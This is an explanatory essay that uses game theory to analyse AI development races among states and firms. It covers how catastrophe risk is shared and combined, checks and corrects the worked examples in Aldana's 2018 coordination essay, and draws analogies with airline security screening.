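# Allocating harm among actors in models of AI catastrophe and coordination

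## Who causes an AI catastrophe and who pays for it in a model

Several states and companies are developing advanced AI, and many researchers think that one of these systems could cause a catastrophe. The losses might fall on everyone, including the state that caused the accident and states that built no AI. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study this situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They specify who can act, what each party can do and how much each party values every outcome, then work out what self-interested parties would do. In these models, whether the parties race or hold back depends largely on who can cause the catastrophe and who suffers the harm.

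The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman about teams that skimp on safety to build the first AI. A 2018 essay on coordination between the United States and China set out the payoffs for two states, either of which can harm both. Most of the other models come from a run of papers in 2025 and 2026 on whether rivals could agree to slow down.

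### Two states, two AIs

Two states, A and B, can each build an advanced AI or hold back. Building gives a state a benefit b of 4, in arbitrary units, and gives the other state nothing. Each AI has a probability p of 10 percent of causing a catastrophe. If one happens, each state suffers a harm h of 30, whoever caused it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this game but uses one number for risk instead of the two used here (p and h). He concedes that a yes-or-no decision to build is mostly a convenient abstraction. He also notes that a rival's AI might bring a state some gain or loss even without a catastrophe, but his argument works either way.

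The *actors*, A and B, are states or companies that develop advanced AI and choose how to do it. An actor's *payoff* is the value of an outcome to it, gains minus losses. Nobody knows in advance whether the catastrophe will happen, so the payoffs include its *expected harm*, which is the probability of the catastrophe times the harm. For one AI, that is 0.1 × 30 = 3. Expected harm treats a 10 percent chance of losing 30 the same as a 1 percent chance of losing 300, which is a significant simplification when the larger loss might be the end of a country.

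Suppose for now that the two risks add up, so that two AIs mean an expected harm of 6 for each state. The payoffs are then:

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| A holds back | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff. In the top left cell, each state gains 4 from its own AI and faces an expected harm of 6 from the two AIs combined, for a payoff of −2. In the top right cell, A gains 4 and B gains nothing, but each faces an expected harm of 3.

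A *best response* is the choice that gives an actor its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If B builds, A gets −2 from building and −3 from holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1 from building and 0 from holding back. Building is A's best response in both cases. A choice that is the best response to everything the other side might do is a *dominant strategy*, and building is dominant for both states.

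A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one in this table is for both states to build, which leaves each with −2 when both could have had 0.

Calling an outcome an equilibrium means only that it is stable. An equilibrium can be terrible for everyone in it, and a game can have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so we can't predict which one they will choose from the definition alone.

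The bad result in the table comes from an *externality*, a harm that one party's action imposes on others. A's AI creates an expected harm of 3 for A and another 3 for B. When A decides whether to build, it weighs only its own 3 against the benefit of 4. A *social planner*, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, would weigh the full 6 against the 4 and leave the AI unbuilt. An actor builds when b is greater than ph, while the planner of a two-state world builds only when b is greater than 2ph. When b is between ph and 2ph, each state builds out of self-interest, and both end up worse off than if neither had built.

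Tan (2025) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this differs from the usual externality in economics. The harm from a usual externality falls entirely on third parties, as when a factory's smoke drifts over a town where its owner does not live. An AI catastrophe would also harm the developer, so in the two-state case the developer has some reason for restraint, but only half as much as the planner.

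### Five games

Game theorists classify two-actor games by how each actor ranks the four possible outcomes. Each outcome is usually written as two letters, with the actor's own choice first. C stands for cooperating (here, holding back) and D for defecting (here, building), so DC means the actor builds while the other holds back.

The table above ranks the outcomes from best to worst as DC, CC, DD, CD, the order that defines the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray.

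Changing the size of the harm alone can change the game. If h falls from 30 to 10, each AI carries an expected harm of 1. Both states still build, but each now gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is more than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. The order is DC, DD, CC, CD, which makes the game *Deadlock*. Diplomats can do little in this game because neither state wants an agreement on mutual restraint.

If h rises to 60, the expected harm is 6 per AI. A state that builds alone gets 4 − 6 = −2, and if both build, each gets 4 − 12 = −8. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so *cooperation is dominant*, and a state needs neither a treaty nor trust in its rival to hold back. Roussel and colleagues find a similar region in their model, which they call "Safe Harmony", where both states perceive catastrophe as so harmful that pausing is rational.

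If the risks are additive, these are the only possibilities, apart from exact ties. Building changes an actor's payoff by b − ph whether or not the other side builds, so one choice always dominates. The other two games arise only if the risks interact.

Conitzer gets one of them by assuming the opposite extreme, that AIs of this kind either always end in ruin or never do, and nobody knows which. A second AI then adds no expected harm, so with h still at 60, joint building gives each state 4 − 6 = −2 instead of −8. If B holds back, A should hold back too (0 against −2). If B builds, A should build too (−2 against −6), because the danger is there anyway and building adds the benefit. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both build.

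This is a *Stag Hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Each player ranks the outcomes CC, DC, DD, CD from best to worst, although DC and DD tie in this example. Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants who share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, either tenant's candles would burn the whole house down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every evening gains no safety by sitting in the dark. Both would be better off if neither lit candles. He suggests that people could end up in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles, out of habit after years of lighting much smaller ones, and that AI developers may be in a similar position.

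*Chicken* requires the opposite kind of interaction, in which two AIs together are more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks, perhaps because they would come into conflict. If h is again 30, and the expected harm is still 3 from a single AI but 9 from two, a state that builds alone gets 1. If both build, each gets −5, which is worse than the −3 it would get by holding back while the other builds. Each state's preference order is therefore DC, CC, CD, DD. Each wants to be the only one that builds, but would back down if it were sure that the other would build.

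| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Dominant strategy | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | build | both build |
| Deadlock | DC, DD, CC, CD | build | both build |
| Chicken | DC, CC, CD, DD | none | exactly one builds |
| Stag Hunt | CC, DC, DD, CD | none | both hold back; both build |
| Cooperation dominant | CC, DC, CD, DD | hold back | both hold back |

(The last column leaves out equilibria in which actors choose at random. Cooperation is also dominant under some other rankings, as long as CC beats DC and CD beats DD.)

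Much of the dispute over whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma is about these rankings. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the sound strategy for states that put survival first. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that either description can be right. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both suffer the same fixed loss. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first. If that increase, multiplied by the gap between the first and second prizes, exceeds the shared loss, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it falls short, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration, much as in the Stag Hunt.

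In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back does little without enforcement, since each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other will, so credible information about the rival's actions may be enough.

### The three choices behind the numbers

Every payoff in these tables depends on three modelling choices, and a modeller has to make all three even if the paper discusses only one.

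One is *each actor's probability of causing harm*, p. The two-state case fixes it at 10 percent. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent for a state that races and wins, and zero for one that pauses. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its own level of safety, so p depends on the competition. A model with a fixed p can show who builds, but it cannot show whether rivalry makes anyone more careless. When behaviour affects the risk, the effect can be large. In one calibrated example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and coordination among them lowers it to 6 percent.

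Another assumption is the *combination rule*, which turns the actors' separate probabilities into one total. Two risks of 10 percent make 20 percent under the *additive rule*, which sums them. If the risks are independent, they make 19 percent under the *at-least-one rule*, which takes the chance that one or more actors cause the catastrophe. They make only 10 percent under the *winner-only rule*, which lets only the first actor to build the AI cause a catastrophe. The rule matters because it fixes how much danger an actor adds when its rival is already building. With h at 60, that difference in added danger alone separated the game in which restraint is dominant from the Stag Hunt. Restraint is harder to secure in the Stag Hunt, even though its total risk is lower. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

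The last is the *sharing rule*, the assumption about how the harm from a catastrophe is divided among the actors and any *bystanders*, parties that are harmed but take no part in development. The rule affects what actors do because each responds only to the harm it expects to bear. In the opening case, a catastrophe destroys 60 in total, 30 for each state, and both states build. If the state that caused the catastrophe bore the whole 60, it would face an expected harm of 6 against a benefit of 4 and would not build. If bystanders bore it all, both states would build, since neither would expect any harm to itself.

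Published models use similar vocabulary but differ on who causes a catastrophe and who bears the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm, however much it harms the rest of the world. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also took wider social losses into account.

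## A two-state model in which each bears the harm of either

Ehrik Aldana was an undergraduate at Yale when he wrote *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay on whether the United States and China could agree on how to develop AI. The essay received an honourable mention for the Yale Review of International Studies' student essay prize, according to the journal's *Acheson Prize* page. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, it also won a prize in GoodAI's contest for solutions to the AI race, although the judges thought none of the 59 entries was a complete solution.

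The essay is worth working through because Aldana writes out each state's payoff in all four outcomes, assumes that both states bear the harm from either AI, and gives numbers that anyone can check. Two of his four numerical examples are not the games he names.

### A regime that builds AI

Each state in the essay chooses whether to cooperate with an "AI Coordination Regime" or defect from it. The regime sets, monitors and enforces safety standards, but states that cooperate still develop AI. They might do so through a single joint team or through separate teams that follow common rules. Either way, the AI they produce may also cause a catastrophe.

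A state's payoff depends on its benefit b from a beneficial AI, its harm h from a catastrophe, and each project's probabilities of producing a beneficial AI, written q below, and of causing harm, p. The subscripts A, B and J stand for A's project, B's project and the joint regime. The payoff also depends on d, the state's share of the regime's benefits. Aldana gives the example of a regime in which whoever reaches AI first takes 60 percent and the other takes 40.

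That makes nine variables for each state and eighteen in all, since each state has its own estimate of every probability and the two may disagree about whose AI is dangerous. State A's payoffs, in the notation used here, are:

| Outcome | Payoff to A |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate (CC) | q_J·b·d − p_J·h |
| A defects alone (DC) | q_J·b·d − p_J·h + q_A·b − p_A·h |
| B defects alone (CD) | q_J·b·d − p_J·h − p_B·h |
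| Both defect (DD) | q_A·b − p_A·h − p_B·h |

A state that defects alone is cheating: it keeps its share of the regime's benefits while covertly running its own project. The state that stays in the regime also keeps its share but faces an additional expected harm from the cheat's AI. If both defect, the regime disappears. Each state's payoff is then the benefit of its own project minus the expected harms from its own AI and its rival's, each multiplied by that state's own h.

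Aldana assumes that the harm is "evenly distributed amongst actors", which could mean that the two states split it, but in his examples each state loses the full h. He also adds the two risks together, which double-counts any future in which both AIs cause a catastrophe.

Two of the eighteen variables, each state's estimate of its rival's chance of building a beneficial AI, appear in none of the payoffs, so a state loses nothing when its rival succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that the first-mover advantage will be decisive. In one example, both states have a 70 percent chance of a beneficial AI when they develop separately. Those cannot both be chances of finishing first, so the payoffs must allow both states to win. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that exactly one country develops the technology and the other collects a second prize.

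### Three quantities that determine the game

Aldana goes straight from the payoffs to numerical examples, without a general rule for which game the states are in. His payoffs do imply one, though it does not appear in the essay. To find it, group the terms into three quantities:

- x is the net value to a state of its own project: its benefit minus the expected harm from its own AI, or q_A·b − p_A·h for state A.
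- y is the net value to that state of the joint regime, q_J·b·d − p_J·h.
- r is the expected harm to that state from its rival's project, p_B·h for state A.

A's payoffs then become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | y | y − r |
| A defects | x + y | x − r |

If B cooperates, A gets x + y by defecting and y by cooperating, so it defects whenever x is positive. If B defects, A gets x − r by defecting and y − r by cooperating, so it defects whenever x is greater than y. The thresholds differ because A's project adds to the regime when B cooperates but replaces it when B defects.

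The expected harm from the rival's AI, r, drops out of both comparisons. When B cooperates there is no such harm, and when B defects, A suffers it whether or not A defects too. If B's AI became ten times as dangerous, A would be much worse off whenever B defected but would make the same choices.

Assuming that r is positive, and leaving out exact ties, the payoffs give this classification:

| Condition | Game |
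|---|---|
| x is above both 0 and y, and x − r is below y | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| x is above both 0 and y, and x − r is above y | Deadlock |
| x is between 0 and y | Chicken |
| x is below both 0 and y | Cooperation dominant |
| x is below 0 but above y | Stag Hunt |

(The Stag Hunt also needs r to be larger than the loss that the state makes under the regime. Otherwise the outcomes do not come in the usual order, although there are still two equilibria.)

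The opening example is the special case of this table in which cooperating means building nothing, so y is 0. With b = 4 and an expected harm of 3 per AI, x is 1 and r is 3, which gives a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken and the Stag Hunt both require x to be between 0 and y, so neither can occur when y is 0. Both are possible in the two-state model, even though the risks are additive, because the regime has a value of its own.

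The value of r does not affect what a state does, but it affects whether the state would want a binding agreement. When defection is dominant, a large r makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both states would gain from being bound to cooperate, and a small r makes it Deadlock, where neither would. A state can therefore weaken the case for an agreement by making its own AI safer, because this lowers r for its rival. The rival then has less to gain from an agreement but the same incentive to defect.

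### Checking the examples

These are the values of x, y and r in Aldana's four examples, with the game that each state is in according to the rule above:

| Aldana's label | State | x | y | r | Game by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | B | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | Deadlock |
| Deadlock | both | 7 | 3.125 | 2.1 | Deadlock |
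| Chicken | both | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | Chicken |
| Stag Hunt | A | −5 | 0.19 | 5.1 | Cooperation dominant |
| Stag Hunt | B | −0.2 | 2.71 | 10.2 | Cooperation dominant |

The Deadlock example works as intended. Each state values a beneficial AI at 13 and a catastrophe at −7. Developing alone, a state has a 0.7 chance of the benefit and a 0.3 chance of the harm, so x is 9.1 − 2.1 = 7. The regime has a 0.75 chance of producing a beneficial AI, of which each state gets half, and a 0.25 chance of a catastrophe, so y is 4.875 − 1.75 = 3.125. If both defect, each also bears the expected harm from the other's AI and gets 7 − 2.1 = 4.9, which is still more than it gets from the regime. The essay gives B's payoff from mutual cooperation as 1.25 instead of 3.125, but the error doesn't change how B ranks the outcomes.

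A slip in the Prisoner's Dilemma example matters more. B gets 3.2 if both states cooperate, 9 if it defects alone and 0.8 if A defects alone. Those three numbers imply that x is 5.8 and r is 2.4, so B should get 3.4 if both defect. The essay prints 2.6. With 2.6, B prefers the regime to mutual defection, as it should in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 3.4 it prefers mutual defection, and only A would want an agreement. (The error could instead be in one of the other three numbers.)

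Aldana asks whether the way a regime distributes its benefits could change the game, and these two examples suggest when it could. In the corrected Prisoner's Dilemma, the two states together get 6.4 from the regime and 5.8 from mutual defection, so both would prefer the regime if A gave B between 0.2 and 0.8 units of its payoff. In the Deadlock example, they together get 6.25 from the regime and 9.8 from mutual defection, so no division of the benefits would make both prefer the regime. Even when a division makes both states want the agreement, each would still gain by cheating, since x is positive.

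The Chicken example is also correct, but Aldana wrongly concludes from it that a rational actor in Chicken should expect to cooperate. In his numbers, a state whose rival cooperates gets 3.6 by cooperating and 4.1 by defecting. The stable outcomes are those in which exactly one state defects and gets 4.1, while the other cooperates and gets −0.9, because defecting would give it −4.

He also expects Chicken to be rare. He associates it with one-off moments when both states have developed a superintelligence but not yet released it, and he thinks such moments are unusual when states have continuous opportunities to coordinate. His payoffs, however, produce Chicken whenever a state's own project is worth something but less than the regime. That seems fairly ordinary for two states considering a treaty, and it may well be the most important case in the model.

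### The Stag Hunt that isn't one

The largest error is in the Stag Hunt. Aldana ranks the outcomes correctly but then calls cooperation the dominant strategy, when a Stag Hunt has no dominant strategy.

His numbers match his description rather than his ranking. In this example, each state values a beneficial AI at 7 and a catastrophe at −17, and neither would gain from its own project. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by staying in the regime and −10.1 by leaving it. If A defects, B gets −7.49 by staying and −10.4 by leaving. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium, and each state cooperates whatever the other does.

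The label affects the policy advice. For a Stag Hunt, Aldana recommends making every effort to persuade rivals of peaceful intent before the opportunity passes, for example by having a national leader dramatically acknowledge the danger in public. This makes sense when each side will cooperate only if it trusts the other. But in his example trust is unnecessary, because a state that understood its own payoffs would stay in the regime even if it were certain its rival was cheating.

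His payoffs can produce a real Stag Hunt, but only if y is negative, which means that the regime itself does each state more harm than good. He suggests that advocates of safety could change the game by convincing the public or the elite that AI could be catastrophic, which would raise the perceived h. Here is what happens if h rises in his Deadlock example and everything else stays the same:

| h | x | y | r | Game |
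|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3.125 | 2.1 | Deadlock |
| 15 | 4.6 | 1.125 | 4.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 40 | −2.9 | −5.125 | 12 | Stag Hunt |
| 100 | −20.9 | −20.125 | 30 | Cooperation dominant |

Aldana is right that greater fear of a catastrophe can turn a hopeless game into a Stag Hunt, but the perceived harm has to more than quadruple, from 7 to just over 30, before a state stops wanting to cheat on a cooperating partner.

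The Stag Hunt in the third row is also strange because both states would be better off with no AI at all. That would give each of them 0, but the model does not include that option. Each gets −5.125 if both cooperate and −14.9 if both defect. If the regime could forbid development, y would be 0 and x would still be negative, so cooperation would be dominant and the states would not need to trust each other.

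Other models produce a Stag Hunt more easily because they combine the risks differently. For example, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the winner-only rule, so a second AI adds no danger. In Aldana's model, by contrast, a second AI always adds its full risk, which gives a state a reason to stay out even when its rival is building. The post's author makes the same point in a reply to a comment, saying that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium across the whole upper range of probabilities.

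### If racing makes both AIs more dangerous

Aldana also assumes that a state's AI is most likely to be harmful when both states defect and less likely when that state defects alone, and that the regime's AI is the least likely to be harmful. He takes this reasoning from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model rival teams skimp on safety to finish first.

His examples do not follow this assumption. In the Deadlock example, a state's own AI has a 0.3 chance of causing harm whether its rival defects or not. The total risk rises from 0.25 under the regime to 0.55 with one defector and 0.6 with two, but only because the number of AIs changes, not because competition makes any project less safe.

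Suppose mutual defection raises each state's p from 0.3 to 0.4. The chance of benefit then falls too, because the chances of benefit and harm sum to 1 in each example for which the essay lists both. Each state gets 7.8 − 2.8 − 2.8 = 2.2 when both defect, which is now less than the 3.125 from the regime, so Deadlock becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If p rises to 0.45, each gets 0.85, which is less than the 1.025 a state would get by staying in the regime while its rival defected, so the game becomes Chicken.

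The rival's risk no longer drops out in this version. If B defects and A stays in the regime, A faces an expected harm of 2.1 from B's project. If A defects as well, B hurries, which raises its p to 0.45 and A's expected harm from B's project to 3.15. A's defection causes the extra 1.05, so A has to count that harm against defecting.

Let s be what a state loses because competition makes its own project worse, and let k be the extra expected harm from its rival's project. A state follows its rival out of the regime only if x − s − k is greater than y. When p is 0.45, s is 3 and x − s is 4, so a state that considered only its own project would still defect. Subtracting k gives 2.95, just below the regime's 3.125, so the state stays.

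None of this discourages the first defection. A state whose rival cooperates still gets 10.125 by cheating and 3.125 by cooperating. That would change only if cheating also made the regime's AI more dangerous, perhaps because the remaining member found out and rushed. The cheating state would then compare x with the extra harm it had provoked, instead of with zero.

### Limits that Aldana acknowledges

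Aldana calls his theory simple and hopes it will prompt further work. He admits that it covers only two actors, although another state could enter the race and complicate it. In the model, the states also play only once and know each other's preferences perfectly, whereas real states deal with each other repeatedly and with incomplete information. Economic policy, ideology and domestic institutions may also affect their diplomacy.

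He also doubts that even the states could put reliable numbers on their capacity or on the risks and benefits. He thinks rough estimates are still worth having, which is reasonable, but some of his results depend on very small differences. In his Stag Hunt example, B gives its own project a 70 percent chance of being beneficial and a 30 percent chance of being harmful, so x is −0.2. If B shifted one percentage point of probability from harm to benefit, x would be 0.04, and B would cheat on a partner that cooperated.

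## From separate risks to one total, and each actor's part of it

Aldana adds the two states' risks together, which is a close approximation when the risks are small. Two independent risks of 1 percent add up to 2 percent, and the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99 percent. But two risks of 50 percent add up to 100 percent, even though both AIs might cause no catastrophe. Many models of AI races use probabilities of 10 percent or more, so their results can depend on how the risks are combined.

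### What each rule assumes about the world

The additive rule suits disasters that can happen more than once. If A's AI could wreck a power grid, and B's AI could wreck it again after the repairs, the expected number of disasters is p_A + p_B. With both probabilities at 0.5, that is one disaster on average. The sum isn't a probability, so it can exceed 1. With both probabilities at 0.6, it is 1.2.

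The at-least-one rule suits a disaster that can happen only once, such as human extinction. If the risks p_A and p_B are independent, the total is 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), which equals p_A + p_B − p_A·p_B. The last term corrects for the overlap between the two risks, which the additive rule counts twice. If both risks are 0.5, the total is 0.75.

The winner-only rule describes a race that ends with the first AI. If A wins with probability w, the total is w·p_A + (1 − w)·p_B, or 0.5 in the same example. Armstrong and colleagues use this rule. In their model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the winner's level of safety alone determines the chance of disaster, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) spreads the race over many rounds, and in each round a team can follow or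 skip safety precautions. The chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winner skipped them, and the losers' shortcuts don't affect it.

A modeller who uses the winner-only rule needs a reason why the loser's AI never becomes dangerous, such as the winner using its own AI to shut down every other project. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much this assumption matters. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one version, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes this transition. In the other, each country's AI remains a danger until that country finishes.

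| | Danger ends with the first to finish | Each country's danger runs its course |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These probabilities of catastrophe are illustrative, not forecasts. The pause removes 73 percentage points of risk if the danger ends at the first arrival, but only 20 if the follower, whose safety research is half as productive, still has to complete its own dangerous period. Gan states that ending the danger at the first arrival is an assumption, not a result of the model.

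Even in the version that ends with the first arrival, the follower can cause a catastrophe before the leader finishes, so a rule that makes the leader's AI safer can raise the total risk. If we ignore the follower, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the process, when its AI is most capable, and gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

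### What one more actor adds

To decide whether to build, an actor needs to know how much its AI would add to the total. Under the at-least-one rule, A adds p_A(1 − p_B), since its AI changes the outcome only if B's AI would not have caused the catastrophe anyway. Here is what A adds under each rule if its own p is 0.3:

| B's p | Additive | At-least-one | Winner-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
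| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.30 |

(The last column assumes that A has an even chance of winning if it builds and that B is certain to win if A does not.)

Under the additive rule, B's behaviour doesn't change how much A adds to the total. Under the at-least-one rule, A has less reason to be careful when B is reckless. If h is 10, building adds 3 to A's expected harm when B is perfectly safe, but only 0.3 when B's p is 0.9. A guaranteed benefit of 1 would therefore tempt A to build in the second case but not the first.

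Under the winner-only rule, A lowers the total whenever it is safer than B, because it might win instead of B. This is the argument for a careful developer to join the race so that a careless one doesn't win. The argument assumes that A's p stays at 0.3 once A joins, but competition may raise it.

### Airlines and baggage

Economists worked out the at-least-one case for other kinds of risk long before they applied it to AI. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on what other firms do. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen checked bags. Screening catches a bomb in a bag the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag transferred from another airline, because there isn't time to inspect transferred bags. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie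 in 1988 came aboard in a transferred bag.

Let p be the chance that an airline without screening loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and t the chance that it passes on a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane. The loss is h, and b is the money an airline saves by not screening. Kunreuther and Heal assume that several bombs do no more damage than one. If neither airline screens, each therefore faces an expected harm of ph + (1 − p)th. An airline will screen whatever the other does only if

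b < ph(1 − t).

An airline with no rival would screen if b were less than ph. The factor (1 − t) appears because screening can't save a plane that a transferred bomb would have destroyed anyway.

In their numerical example, p is 0.2, t is 0.1, h is 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected harm of 200 and is worth the money. If the other doesn't, screening removes only 180 and isn't. There are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Changing the cost of screening changes the game:

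| Cost of screening | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 180 | Cooperation dominant |
| 180 to 200 | Stag Hunt |
| 200 to 280 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Above 280 | Deadlock |

The game is a Stag Hunt when the cost is between ph(1 − t) and ph, a range of width pht. If t were 1 percent, this range would include only the top 1 percent of the costs below ph. The difference between the additive and at-least-one rules therefore matters mainly to people who think the risk from each AI is large.

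The number of actors also matters, and its effect depends on how the harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so even if every airline without screening were certain to pass on a bomb, one airline among very many would have only a 63 percent chance of receiving one. A computer virus, by contrast, can infect every machine on a network, and Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one machine falls to zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

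An AI catastrophe that hits everyone is like the virus. If ten actors each have a p of 0.1, the total is 0.65, but each actor adds only 0.039 to the risk from the other nine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. If each programme had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 51.5 percent, yet stopping any one of them would lower it by less than half a percentage point. The programmes are surely not equally dangerous, though, and the paper warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

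When actors differ, one actor's choice may change what all the others do. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this tipping. Suppose A's AI has a probability p of 0.5 of causing a catastrophe, B's and C's each have a p of 0.2, and a catastrophe costs each actor 100. A gains 60 from building, and B and C gain 12 each. As long as A builds, B's AI adds at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 to B's expected harm, which is less than B's gain, so B builds. The same is true of C. If A stops, B's AI adds at least 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, so B stops, and so does C. If B were persuaded to stop instead, A and C would still build.

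If all three had to choose at once, A would build, since it gains 60 and its AI adds at most 50 to A's expected harm. But A does better by stopping first if the others can see it. When all three build, the total risk is 0.68 and A gets 60 − 68 = −8. When A stops and the others follow, A gets 0.

### A Stag Hunt with a safe regime

With Aldana's additive payoffs, a Stag Hunt requires a joint regime that does its members more harm than good. The at-least-one rule removes this requirement. Suppose each state's own project has a 0.4 chance of producing a beneficial AI worth 14 and a 0.6 chance of causing a catastrophe with a payoff of −10 for each state. A joint project carries no risk and is worth 2 to each state. As in Aldana's model, a state that defects alone keeps its share of the joint project.

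A lone defector gets 2 + 5.6 − 6 = 1.6, and the state it cheats gets 2 − 6 = −4. If both defect, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so each gets 5.6 − 8.4 = −2.8.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −4, 1.6 |
| A defects | 1.6, −4 | −2.8, −2.8 |

A state that trusts its rival cooperates, because 2 is more than 1.6. A state that expects to be cheated defects, because −2.8 is more than −4. Under the additive rule, mutual defection would give each state 5.6 − 12 = −6.4, which is less than −4, so a state would stay in the regime even if its rival cheated. The at-least-one rule makes mutual defection less harmful to each state, and therefore stable.

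This result holds only if the benefits survive a catastrophe. In the table, a state whose own AI succeeds enjoys the full 14 even if its rival's AI causes a disaster. Suppose instead that a catastrophe wipes out all benefits. Mutual defection then gives each state 0.4 × 0.4 × 14 − 8.4 = −6.16, while a state that stays in the regime after its rival leaves gets 0.4 × 2 − 6 = −5.2. Cooperation is dominant again. A reckless rival still weakens a state's reason for care, but it weakens the reason to build by the same factor, since neither care nor building matters if the rival's AI causes a catastrophe anyway.

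An airline pays for screening whether or not a bomb arrives, so this problem doesn't arise in Kunreuther and Heal's model. For AI developers, the closest equivalents to the screening cost are early profits and money saved on safety testing. A rival's recklessness makes these gains more tempting relative to the danger, but it doesn't have that effect on a prize that the catastrophe would destroy.

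### Shared flaws and repeated deployments

All of these calculations assume the risks are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one catastrophe is p_A + p_B minus the chance that both AIs would cause one. With both probabilities at 0.5, the total can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. It is 0.5 if the two AIs share a flaw that makes them either both dangerous or both safe. It is 1.0 if it is certain that exactly one of them is dangerous, in which case the additive rule gives the correct total.

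In Conitzer's duplex, the flaw is fully shared because the whole building is either flammable or not. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a different model, in which the risk depends only on the capability of the more advanced firm, so a firm that stays behind adds no danger.

Rival AIs may well share flaws, since developers learn from one another and sometimes copy one another's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. A stolen copy would have the same flaws as the original.

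A partly shared flaw is probably more realistic than either extreme. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the current way of building AI is so flawed that any AI built that way causes a catastrophe. Otherwise, each actor's AI has an independent 0.125 chance of causing one. Each actor's p is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Two such actors create a total risk of 0.39, compared with 0.51 if their risks were independent. The second actor adds only 0.09 instead of 0.21, so it has less reason to hold back, even though the total risk is lower.

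A shared flaw also makes safety research more valuable to everyone. Finding and fixing it would lower the total from 0.39 to 0.23, more than either actor could lower it by giving up AI.

The same arithmetic applies to one actor that deploys AI repeatedly. If each release has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance after 100 releases is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. Independence is doubtful here too. If the danger comes from a flaw present from the start, 99 safe releases are good evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. They are weaker evidence if each release is much more capable than the one before.

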